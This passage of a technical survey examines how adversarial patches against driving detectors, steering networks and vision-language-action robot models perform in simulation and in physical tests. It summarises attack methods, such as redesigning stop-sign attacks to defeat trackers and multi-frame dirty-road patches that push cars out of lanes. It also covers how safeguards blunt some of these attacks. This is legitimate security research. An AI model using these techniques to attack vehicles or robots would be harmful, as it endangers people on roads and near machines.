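Attackers usually address these problems with EOT, which averages a pattern's effect over many sampled viewing conditions. A detail that works in only a few samples adds little to the average, so the method favours features that work in most of them. If the samples include distances from 2 to 10 metres, for instance, it will tend to replace the small squares in the earlier example with larger blocks of colour.

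The method can't prepare a pattern for changes missing from the samples. If the attacker varies only brightness and contrast, using the same formula as REAP, two different colours stay different as long as $\alpha$ is above zero and no value is clipped. A printer can turn both colours into the same ink, which no number of samples of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would reproduce under those conditions. The Fetch decoys, which weakened when the light changed during the task, had a similar limit.

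Adding more variety while designing a patch doesn't always help. Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes or noise while designing some of their patches. Faster R-CNN missed between 15.4 and 16.1 per cent of signs with these patches, compared with 15.4 per cent with the ordinary small patch. The photographs may already have supplied enough variation in colour and light.

A pattern also becomes less effective when it has to cover a wide range of conditions. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, mounted a seven-inch screen on one robot car and displayed a patch meant to make another car's detector mistake a nearby road sign for a stop sign. A single patch designed for all distances succeeded in 15 to 30 per cent of frames, depending on the sign. Switching between three patches, each designed for its own range of distances,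 raised success to between 18 and 40 per cent, but this can't be done with a printed sheet.

### A stop sign in a simulator and on a road

Physical tests could show how much effectiveness a pattern loses, but researchers seldom run them in a way that allows comparison. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that papers often present isolated successes, which hide how limited a patch is. It proposes showing patches on screens in a fixed set-up, so that all are tested under the same conditions. This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't test the effect of printing.

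In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared a real road with a simulator. They used ShapeShifter, an existing attack that covers a stop sign with a pattern intended to hide it from a detector. They printed the pattern, fixed it over a portable stop sign on a closed road and drove towards it at 10 miles an hour from 300 feet away, filming through the windscreen with a phone. They made 20 of these drives, with the sign in different places. They also recorded one approach in a simulator on a road of similar shape.

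For every frame, Shen and colleagues recorded the detector's confidence that there was a stop sign, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the simulated approach and each of the real ones. The correlations averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. The researchers take this as evidence that simulation is faithful enough for testing attacks of this type.

The result is encouraging but limited, because the correlation compares how confidence rises and falls during an approach and ignores its level. For example, if the simulated confidence is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 at three points on the road and the real confidence is 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet with the threshold of 0.3 that Shen and colleagues used for this detector, the attack would hide the sign at all three points in the simulator and at none on the road.

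Confidence also tends to change with distance for any sign, attacked or not, because closer signs appear larger in the image. Part of the correlation may reflect this rather than the adversarial pattern. Running the same comparison with an ordinary stop sign would show how much. Shen and colleagues report that all 20 correlations were statistically significant, but successive video frames closely resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

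An appendix to the survey contains a better test of whether simulated success rates match physical ones. ShapeShifter hid the simulated sign at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, while the original paper reported 11 of 15 with a real printed sign. The two results differed at only one position. A second attack, Robust Physical Perturbations, succeeded in 66.4 per cent of simulated frames, against a published physical rate of 63.5 per cent. Both simulated rates were within 7 percentage points of the physical ones, although the comparison spans different laboratories and cameras, and Shen and colleagues had to rebuild the second attack themselves.

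This is consistent with REAP. Hingun and colleagues point out that earlier demonstrations on stop signs used patterns about as large as their own large attack, which still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on detectors without adversarial training. A pattern of that size covers many pixels and can work through broad areas of colour. Small patches have much less of both, so a slight error in the simulator's lighting can make its predictions about them badly wrong.

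### Teaching the simulator about the camera

If lighting matters this much, an obvious improvement is to light all parts of a simulated image consistently. This is harder when a second program supplies the gradients for the attack object, as in UNDREAM. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* that earlier versions of this method passed only positions from CARLA to the second program. Their version also passes the scene's conditions, so that the second program can draw the car to match.

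This ought to help, but they report no comparison with and without the extra information, and they tested only in simulation. A simple experiment would be to design the same texture with and without that information and put each version back into CARLA. This would measure how much matching helps between two renderers, though a real camera could still undo the benefit.

Chahe and colleagues instead learned from examples how the screen and camera change an image. They displayed a varied set of patch-like images on their screen, photographed them with the robot's camera, and cropped and straightened the photographs to line up with the originals. They then trained a small network, SIT-Net, to turn each original into its photographed version. The network has only two layers and was trained to match both the individual pixels and the broader visual features of the photograph. While designing an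 attack, they passed the patch through SIT-Net before inserting it into the training images, so the optimisation used colours close to those the camera would capture.

Patches designed without SIT-Net worked when software overlaid them on images, but their success rate dropped to zero on the real screen. With SIT-Net, fixed and switching patches on the screen succeeded in 15 to 40 per cent of frames. The detector never reported a false stop sign when the screen showed no patch. Chahe and colleagues don't give a success rate for the overlaid patches, so the remaining loss between simulation and screen is unknown.

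A correction like SIT-Net might also have strengthened the monitor attack on the robot car, since that team suspected that the monitor had altered the pattern.

In Chahe and colleagues' tests, printed patches did far worse than patches shown on a screen, succeeding in only 1 to 3 per cent of frames. The team attributes this to the printability penalty, which restricted the colours. But a screen also emits light, which helps it keep its contrast in a dim room, and SIT-Net had been trained for the screen, not the printer. An attacker could photograph a set of printed samples and train a similar network on those. Until somebody does, the printed result is a reason not to assume that a correction learned for one medium will work for another. The same caution applies to a new camera or new lighting, although Chahe and colleagues report that patches trained indoors still worked outdoors at several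 times of day, with room for improvement in harsh light.

Neural rendering also reproduces the typical colours and blur of the camera that photographed the scene. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, by Lindström, Hess and colleagues, compared how three networks that locate objects around a car performed on such renderings and on real photographs of the same views. No attack was involved. The worst affected network, FCOS3D, fell 58 per cent in average precision, from 32.2 on real images to 13.5 on rendered ones. BEVFormer fell 24 per cent.

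Results from the same rendered scene can apply to the real world much better for one network than for another, so an engineer would need to measure this gap for the particular policy under test. If the network already misses cars without the adversarial pattern in the renderings, the renderer may be the cause of a failure under attack.

Lindström and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the networks further on real images that another network had altered to resemble renderings. The loss fell to 24 per cent for FCOS3D and 14 per cent for BEVFormer. A third network, PETR, also improved on rendered images, but its precision on real ones dropped from 38.6 to 31.4. An attack on a retrained network may be a poor guide to attacks on the original, as with the robot car, whose network had also been trained on rendered images.

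They also checked which measures of image quality best predict whether a network will respond in the same way to a rendering. Scores that compare perceptual features correlated with the agreement between detections at a strength of about 0.66, while scores that compare pixels or local structure reached only about 0.5. Perceptual scores are therefore the better guide when choosing between two copies of a scene, but they leave more than half of the variation in agreement unexplained.

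All these figures come from daytime scenes without heavy rain, because current methods couldn't reproduce lens flare or spray. They also come from viewpoints close to those of the original photographs. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car 2 metres sideways, the agreement between BEVFormer's detections on rendered and real images fell from 77 to 60 per cent. Some of that decline may come from the unusual viewpoint, which could cause detection errors even in a real photograph. But a successful attack on a steering policy moves the car sideways, so the simulated images become less reliable as the attack takes effect.

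## Whether a wrong output becomes a wrong motion

Even if a pattern still works after being printed and captured by a camera, and the policy outputs the wrong steering angle, the machine has to move far enough in the wrong direction to do harm. One bad camera frame almost never moves it that far. The errors have to last, and they have to get through the software and machinery between the network and the wheels.

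### From degrees to centimetres

Engineers often estimate a car's path with the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as a bicycle whose tyres never slip. When the front wheels turn by a small angle $\delta$, in radians, the car's heading changes at a rate of $v\delta/L$, where $v$ is its speed and $L$ is its wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. After a time $t$, the car points $v\delta t/L$ away from its original direction and moves sideways at $v$ times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement gives

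$$y \approx \frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2L}$$

A car like the one in the study by Stocco and colleagues might travel at 1.4 metres a second (5 kilometres an hour) along the centre of a straight track 52 centimetres wide. If we assume a wheelbase of 17 centimetres and a camera that delivers 21 frames a second, a steering error of 5 degrees carries the car to the edge, 26 centimetres away, in about 0.7 seconds, or 15 frames. If the error lasts only five frames, a third as long, the car shifts by about 3 centimetres, roughly a ninth of that distance.

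After those five frames the car also points about 10 degrees off course, so it would keep drifting even if the wheels straightened. If the policy recovers and steers just as hard the other way, the car drifts another 3 centimetres over the next five frames before it is parallel to the track. It ends up about 6 centimetres from the centre, still well within the track.

The formula assumes a constant speed, small angles and wheels that reach 5 degrees instantly, and it counts the car as off the track only when its centre crosses the edge. Using the exact circular path instead of the small-angle approximation changes the time by about 1 per cent. The wheelbase matters more, as a car with a 25-centimetre wheelbase would need 18 frames to leave the track. The formula also ignores the policy's steering corrections. A real attack has to keep the wheels turned while the camera shows the car moving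 further from the centre, and a well-trained lane-keeping network will tend to steer back.

### Slow steering and late recovery

Suppose the car's software averages the last ten steering commands. A 5-degree error lasting five frames then turns the wheels by at most 2.5 degrees. But averaging spreads the error over more frames without reducing its sum, and the car's final change of heading depends on that sum. Without a correction, the car still ends up about 10 degrees off course, slightly later. Smoothing helps mainly because it gives the policy time to react and because errors that alternate between left and right cancel out. A limit on the steering angle, or on how fast it can change, removes part of the error.

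Lag can also make an attack worse. In the small-car example, suppose 0.2 seconds pass between the last bad frame and the start of the correction, and the wheels are straight during that time. The car drifts almost 5 centimetres further and finishes about 10.5 centimetres from the centre. The dynamics gap can therefore make a simulator understate the shift if it leaves out this lag, or overstate it if it leaves out the real car's steering limits.

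The effect of speed depends on where the pattern is. A sign beside the track stays in view over a fixed distance, so a faster car's camera captures it in fewer frames. If the error lasts over a distance $d$, then $t = d/v$ and the shift is $\delta d^2/(2L)$, which does not depend on speed. But the drift during a delay still grows with speed. If the small car went twice as fast and the error covered the same distance, the car would finish about 15 centimetres from the centre.

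### A driver who carried out the errors

The steering error from a roadside pattern tends to grow as the car gets closer. In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) designed roadside signs that look almost like ordinary Apple and McDonald's advertisements but mislead steering networks. They filmed the printed signs from a human-driven car passing at 20 miles an hour, starting 70 feet away, and then ran the steering network DAVE-2 on the videos.

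Over the first ten frames, the steering error averaged 3.2 degrees with the Apple sign and 1.3 degrees with the McDonald's sign. Over the last ten, it averaged 11.2 and 8.3 degrees, and it peaked at 19.2 degrees in the last frame of the McDonald's drive. With the ordinary signs, the error never exceeded 2.2 degrees.

As with the Pisa group's poster, the pattern had most of its effect when little time was left for it to move the car.

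The network did not control the car in these drives, so the test was open-loop. To estimate the resulting motion, Kong and colleagues asked a human driver to reproduce the computed steering errors at 5 miles an hour, for one second per frame. With the adversarial sign, the car veered 1.5 metres off its path and onto the kerb in 10 seconds. The car did not reach the kerb with any other sign, but it strayed 0.47 metres with the ordinary advertisement, so the attack may not account for all 1.5 metres.

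Kong and colleagues avoided simulators because simulated results often fail to carry over to real cars, but their proxy probably exaggerates the motion. If the 20 analysed frames covered the whole 70-foot approach, the filmed car travelled about 1.1 metres per frame, while the human driver covered 2.2 metres per frame. The sideways shift from a given steering error grows with the square of the distance travelled, so the same sequence of errors would shift the car about four times as far in the proxy. The human driver also replaced the steering controller, so the proxy left out the controller's delays and limits.

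### A dirty patch on the road

A commercial driver-assistance system can make a single bad camera frame almost harmless. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, open-source software that adds automatic steering and speed control to ordinary cars. On the cars they considered, the steering angle can change by only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. So even if one attacked frame makes the software command a 90-degree turn at 45 miles an hour, the car shifts by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives.

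However, this limit restricts how fast the steering angle changes, not how large it can become. The angle can grow steadily during an attack, and the car's sideways shift then grows with the cube of the attack's duration. Ten bad frames in a row can move the car about a thousand times as far sideways as one.

Sato and colleagues therefore optimised their patch, which looks like a dirty road repair, over a whole drive. They started from a video of the road, used the bicycle model to calculate where the patch would send the car, and warped each later frame to show the view from there. With 12-metre patches, this method pushed the car out of its lane in 66 per cent of scenarios, while patches optimised on a single frame with EOT never did. With 36-metre patches, the rates were 100 per cent for this method and 50 per cent for the single-frame one. A longer patch gives the error more time to build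 up, but it is a very large object to lay on a road.

They tested the attack in four ways, which differ in how much of the chain from patch to collision was real:

| Test | How the attack entered | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Patch drawn into real video | A calculated path | Car left its lane in at least 97.5% of scenarios |
| Driving simulator | Patch on a simulated road | A simulated car | Collision in every run |
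| Paper road at 1:12 scale | Printed patch in front of OpenPilot's own camera | Nothing | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 23.4° planned |
| Toyota Camry | False lane positions inserted by software | A real car | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

In the recorded drives, the car left its lane after 0.9 seconds on average, while a driver typically needs about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. The Camry drove at 28 miles an hour past boxes just outside its lane and missed them in all ten runs without an attack. In the ten attacked runs, its automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in five, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact.

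The Camry test is good evidence that OpenPilot and a real steering system will turn a sustained perception error into a collision. But the test used false lane positions from a simulated attack at the same speed, with no patch on the road. OpenPilot kept receiving these positions regardless of how the real car moved, whereas the effect of a printed patch might have changed with the car's angle. The paper-road test did use a printed patch and a real camera, but the camera was on a tripod. Every run ended in a collision both in the simulator and in the Camry, so the results also can't show whether the simulator exaggerated the swerve.

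### Stop signs that vanish too far away

Self-driving software usually passes the detector's results to a *tracker*, which keeps an object on record for a while even if the detector misses it in a few frames. Researchers score most stop-sign attacks on the detector alone. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such attacks would make a car run the sign.

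The researchers printed full-size stop signs with patterns from earlier attacks and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine stretches and measured how often a detector missed the sign in each. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour and randomly deleted the car's detections of the sign at the measured rates. The error rates therefore came from real signs and a real camera, but the tracking, braking and motion were simulated.

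The table compares the published success rates with how often the same detectors missed an ordinary sign, averaged over the nine stretches in the same way. SIB and FTE are two of the earlier attacks.

| Detector | Attack | Attacked sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Runs past the stop line under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Robust Physical Perturbations | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
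| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time yet caused no traffic violations. Much of that contrast arises because they did not subtract a baseline for how often the detector misses ordinary signs. YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away, and the 71.2 per cent success rate includes all of those misses. The attack's net effect was only about 5 percentage points.

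The rest of the explanation is where the misses occurred. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the SIB attack made YOLOv3 miss it in only 10 per cent of frames, so the tracker still had the sign on record when the car had to brake.

A tracker can also turn a modest improvement in the attack into a large change in the outcome. Suppose the tracker drops a sign after the detector misses it in six consecutive frames, and that the misses are independent. The chance that the detector misses the sign in any particular six frames is 5 per cent if it misses 60 per cent of frames overall, and 53 per cent if it misses 90 per cent.

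Wang and colleagues showed this by redesigning the attacks. They concentrated on the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake, and gave more weight to small images of the sign, because the sign is small and distant in most of the frames an approaching car records. For the three attacks they redesigned, the overall success rate rose by 17 to 21 percentage points. The violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 72 per cent. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 10 per cent of runs at 25 miles an hour, 80 per cent at 30 and 100 per cent at 35. A faster car has to begin braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

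The original result of zero violations also depended on hard braking. Braking distance is $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is speed and $a$ is deceleration. At 35 miles an hour, the car needs about 20 metres to stop if it slows at 6 metres per second squared, but 36 metres at 3.4. With the gentler braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20 or 50 per cent of runs, depending on the tracker settings. Wang and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary sign under those conditions, and YOLOv5 often missed ordinary signs beyond 30 metres, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

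Deleting detections independently in each frame may have made the original attacks look weaker than they were. Consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Real misses therefore come in longer runs than random ones, which makes a tracker more likely to lose the sign.

The result also does not hold for every kind of object. An unmodified printed shirt from earlier research, intended to hide a pedestrian, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs, although Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for ordinary clothes for comparison.

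### Software that overrules the network

Trackers are only one kind of safeguard. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They optimised patches against each program's neural network and placed them in the scene, leaving the rest of the program unchanged.

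Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. Against TCP, a patch of random noise did not stop the car, and neither did an optimised patch that had not been corrected for the simulator's colours. The result was the same in three repetitions.

Patches meant to make the car steer the wrong way failed. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's network plan a path to the left, but the car didn't turn left. At a right-hand bend, patches made the networks in TCP and NEAT plan a weaker turn, but both cars still went round the bend.

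Wong and colleagues traced the failures to two parts of the software, a rule and a standard PID controller. Both networks output *waypoints*, a list of positions the car should pass through. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, the rule discards them and steers towards the target. Otherwise, the controller turns them into steering commands. It reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, so it can smooth out a brief disturbance.

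When the researchers switched off TCP's GPS rule, the patches made the car leave its lane. NEAT still followed the bend without its rule, probably because its PID controller gave some protection against the uneven errors a patch causes. But when the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant wrong angle, the controller passed it on and the car left its lane.

With the GPS rule on, even a constant wrong steering angle didn't take either car out of its lane. Wong and colleagues calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30 per cent of the locations in the simulated town. The rule might protect a real car less, because GPS positions can be metres off, so designers might have to allow larger deviations before it takes over.

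Nothing comparable overruled a false command to stop. A stopped car also keeps the patch in view, whereas a swerve can take the patch out of view. The Fetch arm likewise kept in view the decoys that attracted it.

The evaluation ran entirely in simulation, and the team switched off CARLA's lighting effects on the patches to make their colours more predictable. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors get through the software than of how often a printed patch would cause them. A simulator can run the same safeguard rules as the real car, so the safeguards are not part of the dynamics gap. A test that leaves them out will overstate the danger, whether it is run in simulation or on the road.

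### Braking too late

In cruise control, the right correction can still come too late. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital attack on the part of OpenPilot that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Malicious software alters the pixels around that car so that the network overestimates its distance.

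A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second will hit it in 2 seconds unless it slows down. If an adversarial perturbation adds 15 metres to the estimated distance, the software calculates 5 seconds and may accelerate. The estimate can recover as soon as the perturbation stops, but if the car has accelerated, it still has the extra speed and less room to brake.

In simulation without safety features, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs when it began at a dangerous moment, with the car close to the one in front and gaining on it. With random timing, the same kind of perturbation caused collisions in 3.5 per cent of runs. The random attacks also lasted no more than 2.5 seconds, so the difference could be due to timing, duration or both.

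Zhou and colleagues then added emergency braking, limits on acceleration and a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. If the emergency brakes relied on the attacked camera, 82.6 per cent of runs still ended in a collision. With a separate camera, the brakes acted in every run, but too late to prevent a collision in 48.7 per cent of them.

The team also tested the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot, again by altering pixels in software. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the distance estimate was wrong by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, a second copy of the network processed the altered images while the original controlled the car, and the average error was 15.3 metres. These were open-loop tests of perception, because the altered images did not affect the driving.

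For a closed-loop test, Zhou and colleagues built a mock car from plastic pipe with a picture of a real car's rear attached, and moved the mock car with two small robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away at 28 miles an hour. Without the attack, it slowed down and followed at a safe distance. Under attack, it hit the mock car even though its emergency braking system was active. The warning came about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision.

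This is a real closed-loop failure of the same kind as the simulated one. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the test, so there is no physical collision rate to compare with the simulated ones. The perturbation was also never printed, and it changed as the car moved, which a printed sheet on the back of a vehicle couldn't do.

### A walking robot, with no camera in the way

None of these driving studies measures how differently a simulated and a real vehicle move in response to the same error. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, which uses ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They attacked a walking controller that a team had used in an underground robotics competition.

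A second neural network learned by trial and error, in simulation, how to make the robot fall. It could change the robot's velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres a second, with a similar limit on turning, and add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own orientation. Each value could change by no more than a tenth of its maximum every fiftieth of a second, which ruled out sudden jumps. The false values went directly into the controller, so rendering, printing and lighting did not affect the attack. The same controller ran in simulation and on the robot, unlike in the small-car study, which trained separate networks for each setting.

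With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the simulated robot fell over on flat ground. The real robot also lost its balance, but a safety stop ended the test before it hit the floor. When Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, both robots stayed upright, so the point of failure was between 2 and 3 degrees in both simulation and the physical test.

Errors of this size are realistic. When the real robot walked across a flat indoor floor without an attack, its orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees. The sequence of errors mattered as well as their size. In a simulated test of a simpler controller, random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis never knocked the robot over in 1,000 trials, while a learned sequence within the same limit did so every time. Within the chosen limits, neither false commands nor orientation errors alone made the competition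 controller fail, but the two together did.

Shi and colleagues also trained the controller further on simulated attacks. New attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees then failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also disturbed the robot.

The agreement between simulation and the real robot is the best evidence here that a simulator can predict how a real machine will respond to a misleading input. But it comes from one type of robot and a few error sizes, and the study doesn't report the number of physical trials. The controller had also learned to walk in simulations with varied physical conditions so that it would work on the real robot, which makes close agreement more likely than for an arbitrary machine.

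In simulation, the attacking network could also push on the robot's feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. The team left these attacks out of the physical comparison because they had no way to apply the same forces to the real robot. Simulation and reality would be most likely to disagree on these attacks, because contact with the ground is hard to simulate accurately.

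## Whether the published comparisons measure the same thing

Few comparisons between simulation and reality are as closely matched as the ANYmal test. When other conditions also change between the simulated and real tests, as they did in the small-car study, those changes may cause most of a difference in success rates, or may cancel out a difference that simulation does cause.

Tests of patches against VLA models show the problem most clearly, because some of their "physical" results come entirely from a simulator.

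### A column labelled "physical"

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called UPA-RFAS. The attacker optimises a square patch on one VLA model (the *surrogate*) and uses it against others (the *victims*) whose inner workings the attacker can't see. The patch disturbs the surrogate's internal representation of the image and draws its attention away from the objects that matter for the task.

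Their main results table has a simulated column and a physical one. With no patch, the victim model OpenVLA-oft-w completes 98.25 per cent of its tasks. With the patch, its success rate falls to 5.75 per cent in the simulated column but only to 40.25 per cent in the physical one. A reader could easily conclude that a real robot withstood the attack much better than a simulated one.

However, no real robot took part in that test. Both figures come from LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with four groups of tabletop tasks, and the labels "simulated" and "physical" refer to how Lu and colleagues made each patch. For the simulated column, the surrogate was a version of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, with extra training on LIBERO tasks. For the physical column, it was the original OpenVLA, and the images came from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robot manipulation.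 They then tested both patches on the same victim in LIBERO. The clean success rate is 98.25 per cent in both columns, and a real arm is unlikely to match a simulated one exactly.

The 34.5-point difference is therefore between two separately optimised patches in one simulator. It concerns transfer from real images to simulated ones, but an engineer worried about simulated attacks needs to know about transfer in the other direction. The first patch also had an advantage because its surrogate, like the victim, was trained on LIBERO images.

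*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the label "physical" to patches made from BridgeData V2 and evaluated in LIBERO.

Lu and colleagues give two reasons why physical transfer is harder. Real images have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones, so a patch has to work on a wider range of images. A real robot's smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy can also partly make up for bad decisions.

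Both reasons are plausible for real robots, but the second can't explain the gap in the table, because both patches were tested on the same simulated arm. The first might, although Wang, Han and colleagues suggest that the variety of real images has the opposite effect, because varied scenes give the robot more opportunities for large errors. In one version of their attack, patches made from real images changed the model's actions by 32.6 per cent on their measure, compared with 21.0 per cent for patches made from simulated images.

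### Gaps that depend on the victim

Lu and colleagues tested their patches on several victim models, and the size of the gap varies among them. The table gives average success rates in LIBERO.

| Victim | No patch | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% | 2.25 points |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% | 34.5 points |
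| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% | 18 points |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% | −2.5 points |

Against OpenVLA, on which both surrogates are based, the two patches make nearly every run fail, which leaves little room for a difference between them. π0 has a different design, and neither patch affects it much. The small reversal for π0 is within the chance variation of 400 runs per patch. The gap is wide only for the two victims in between. A team could therefore report that the source of the images hardly matters if it tested only OpenVLA, or that the source matters a great deal if it tested only OpenVLA-oft-w.

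Averages over many victims can hide the same problem. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a patch that the model would mistake for the robot's own arm, causing it to plan movements from the wrong place. In LIBERO, the patch caused failures in 61.64 per cent of runs when made from simulated images and 63.68 per cent when made from real ones. On these figures, real images appear to produce a slightly stronger patch.

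Fu and colleagues' average for the simulated patch covers 11 victims, while their average for the patch made from real images covers 12. They left the extra victim out of the first average because it served as the surrogate for the simulated patch. That victim failed every run with the real-image patch. Over the 11 victims that both averages share, the rates are 61.6 per cent for the simulated patch and 60.4 per cent for the real-image patch.

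Three of the 11 are versions of OpenVLA that failed in at least 99 per cent of runs with either patch, so they couldn't have revealed a difference between the patches. The four versions of UniVLA are more informative, although one of them also failed every run. Their average failure rate was about 74 per cent with each patch, which is fair evidence that this attack works about equally well from either source. The four versions of CronusVLA failed in 21 per cent of runs with the simulated patch and 18 per cent with the other, compared with 8 per cent with no patch. All these results come from the simulator, and Fu and colleagues accurately call their second test "Real-to-Sim".

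### Three real trials, or nine

Lu and colleagues also tried their patch on a real robot and report those trials in an appendix. The robot failed every time it attempted to grasp, place or manipulate an object. The number of trials is unclear because the appendix describes trials across the three tasks "3 times", which suggests nine, but then refers to three trials.

If there were three trials and three failures, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate is 29 to 100 per cent. A robot that failed 29 per cent of the time would fail every trial in about one in 40 sets of three. With nine failures in nine trials, the lower limit rises to 66 per cent.

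The difference matters because Lu and colleagues show unattacked runs for comparison but don't report how often the real robot fails without an attack. If it failed 40 per cent of its unattacked runs, three failures in a row would happen about 6 per cent of the time even if the patch had no effect, and nine in a row about once in 4,000 attempts.

The real robot's failure rate of 100 per cent is also above the 60 per cent in the column labelled "physical". Someone who confused the two tests could cite the same paper to argue either that the attack is weaker in the real world or that it isn't.

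Wang, Han and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 100 trials on a UR10e industrial robot arm filmed by one fixed webcam. They report that the attack succeeded in more than 43 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent in simulation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 43 successes in 100 trials is about 34 to 53 per cent, so chance can't explain the drop.

The reason for the drop is harder to identify, because the real test differed from the simulated ones in several ways, any of which could have caused it. In the simulated tests, software pasted the patch into the image and the robot performed LIBERO tasks. The real test used a different robot, camera and set of tasks, and the webcam had to capture the patch.

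Wang, Han and colleagues also report the 43 per cent without saying how often the real arm failed with no patch. In LIBERO, their models failed 23.5 per cent of the time without the patch, which leaves a net attack effect of 76.5 percentage points. If the real arm never failed without the patch, the net effect was 43 points. If it failed as often as the simulated models did, and the 43 per cent includes every failed run, the net effect was only about 20 points. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the models failed 46 per cent of the time without the patch. If the real arm failed that often, the 43 per cent would show no effect from the patch. The attack's net effect could therefore be anywhere from about 34 to 77 points smaller on the real arm than in simulation.

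### Where researchers put the patch

An attack can also look strong or weak depending on how researchers set up the scene. Liu and colleagues placed their patches under the object the robot had to handle. They also tested one of the optimised patches at three other places on the simulated table. Average task success across five policies was 38 per cent with the patch under the object and between 72 and 85 per cent with it elsewhere.

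For FastWAM, the patch's position mattered more than its pattern. FastWAM completed 62 per cent of its tasks with a random patch under the object, and at least 76 per cent with the optimised patch in any other position tested. A laboratory that printed the optimised patch and laid it beside the object might conclude that the attack hadn't transferred, even though the patch would have had little effect there in the simulator either. Lu and colleagues conclude from their real trials that their patch works regardless of its position, but three trials are too few to rule out an effect of this size.

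Liu and colleagues also ran six tasks in which the robot had to handle two objects, with the patch under the second one. The policies completed only 10 of 300 runs. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had handled the first object correctly, so the patch hadn't disabled it from the start. However, this test had no random patch. All six tasks came from LIBERO's group of long tasks, on which a random patch had lowered FastWAM's success from 93 to 42 per cent.

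Finally, they printed two of their patches and report that both disrupted a real robot. They describe the protocol and results only in a supplement, so the paper itself gives no trial count or failure rate to compare with the simulated figures.

### The same attack in different hands

Results for the same attack can differ widely even when all the tests are run in simulation. Wang, Han and colleagues reported that the strongest version of their attack, made from BridgeData V2 images, caused OpenVLA to fail every run in all four groups of LIBERO tasks. When Fu and colleagues repeated the attack to compare it with their own, using the same surrogate, image collection and simulator, OpenVLA failed in 36 per cent of runs. Without an attack, OpenVLA's failure rates were similar in the two papers, at 23.5 and 25.6 per cent.

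The two results differ by 64 points, possibly because the teams optimised the patch for different lengths of time or pasted it in different places. That difference is larger than the 57 points between the simulated and real tests by Wang, Han and colleagues.

UPA-RFAS gave similarly inconsistent results. Both teams tested it in LIBERO, but Lu and colleagues found that it lowered π0's success rate from 92 to 86 per cent, while Liu and colleagues found a drop from 93 to 49 per cent. Liu and colleagues had adapted the attack to a different surrogate and put the patch under the object.

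Differences in procedure could create a large gap between one team's simulated result and another team's physical result, or hide a real one. The stop-sign comparison by Shen and colleagues relied on other laboratories' physical results, so such differences could have hidden a real loss of effectiveness in the physical world.

### Photographs of printed pictures

Some physical tests don't involve a robot. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes AdvAD, a patch meant to stop detectors from finding objects. In one test, the researchers printed pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. In another, they placed printed patches in real indoor and outdoor scenes and recorded what the detectors found.

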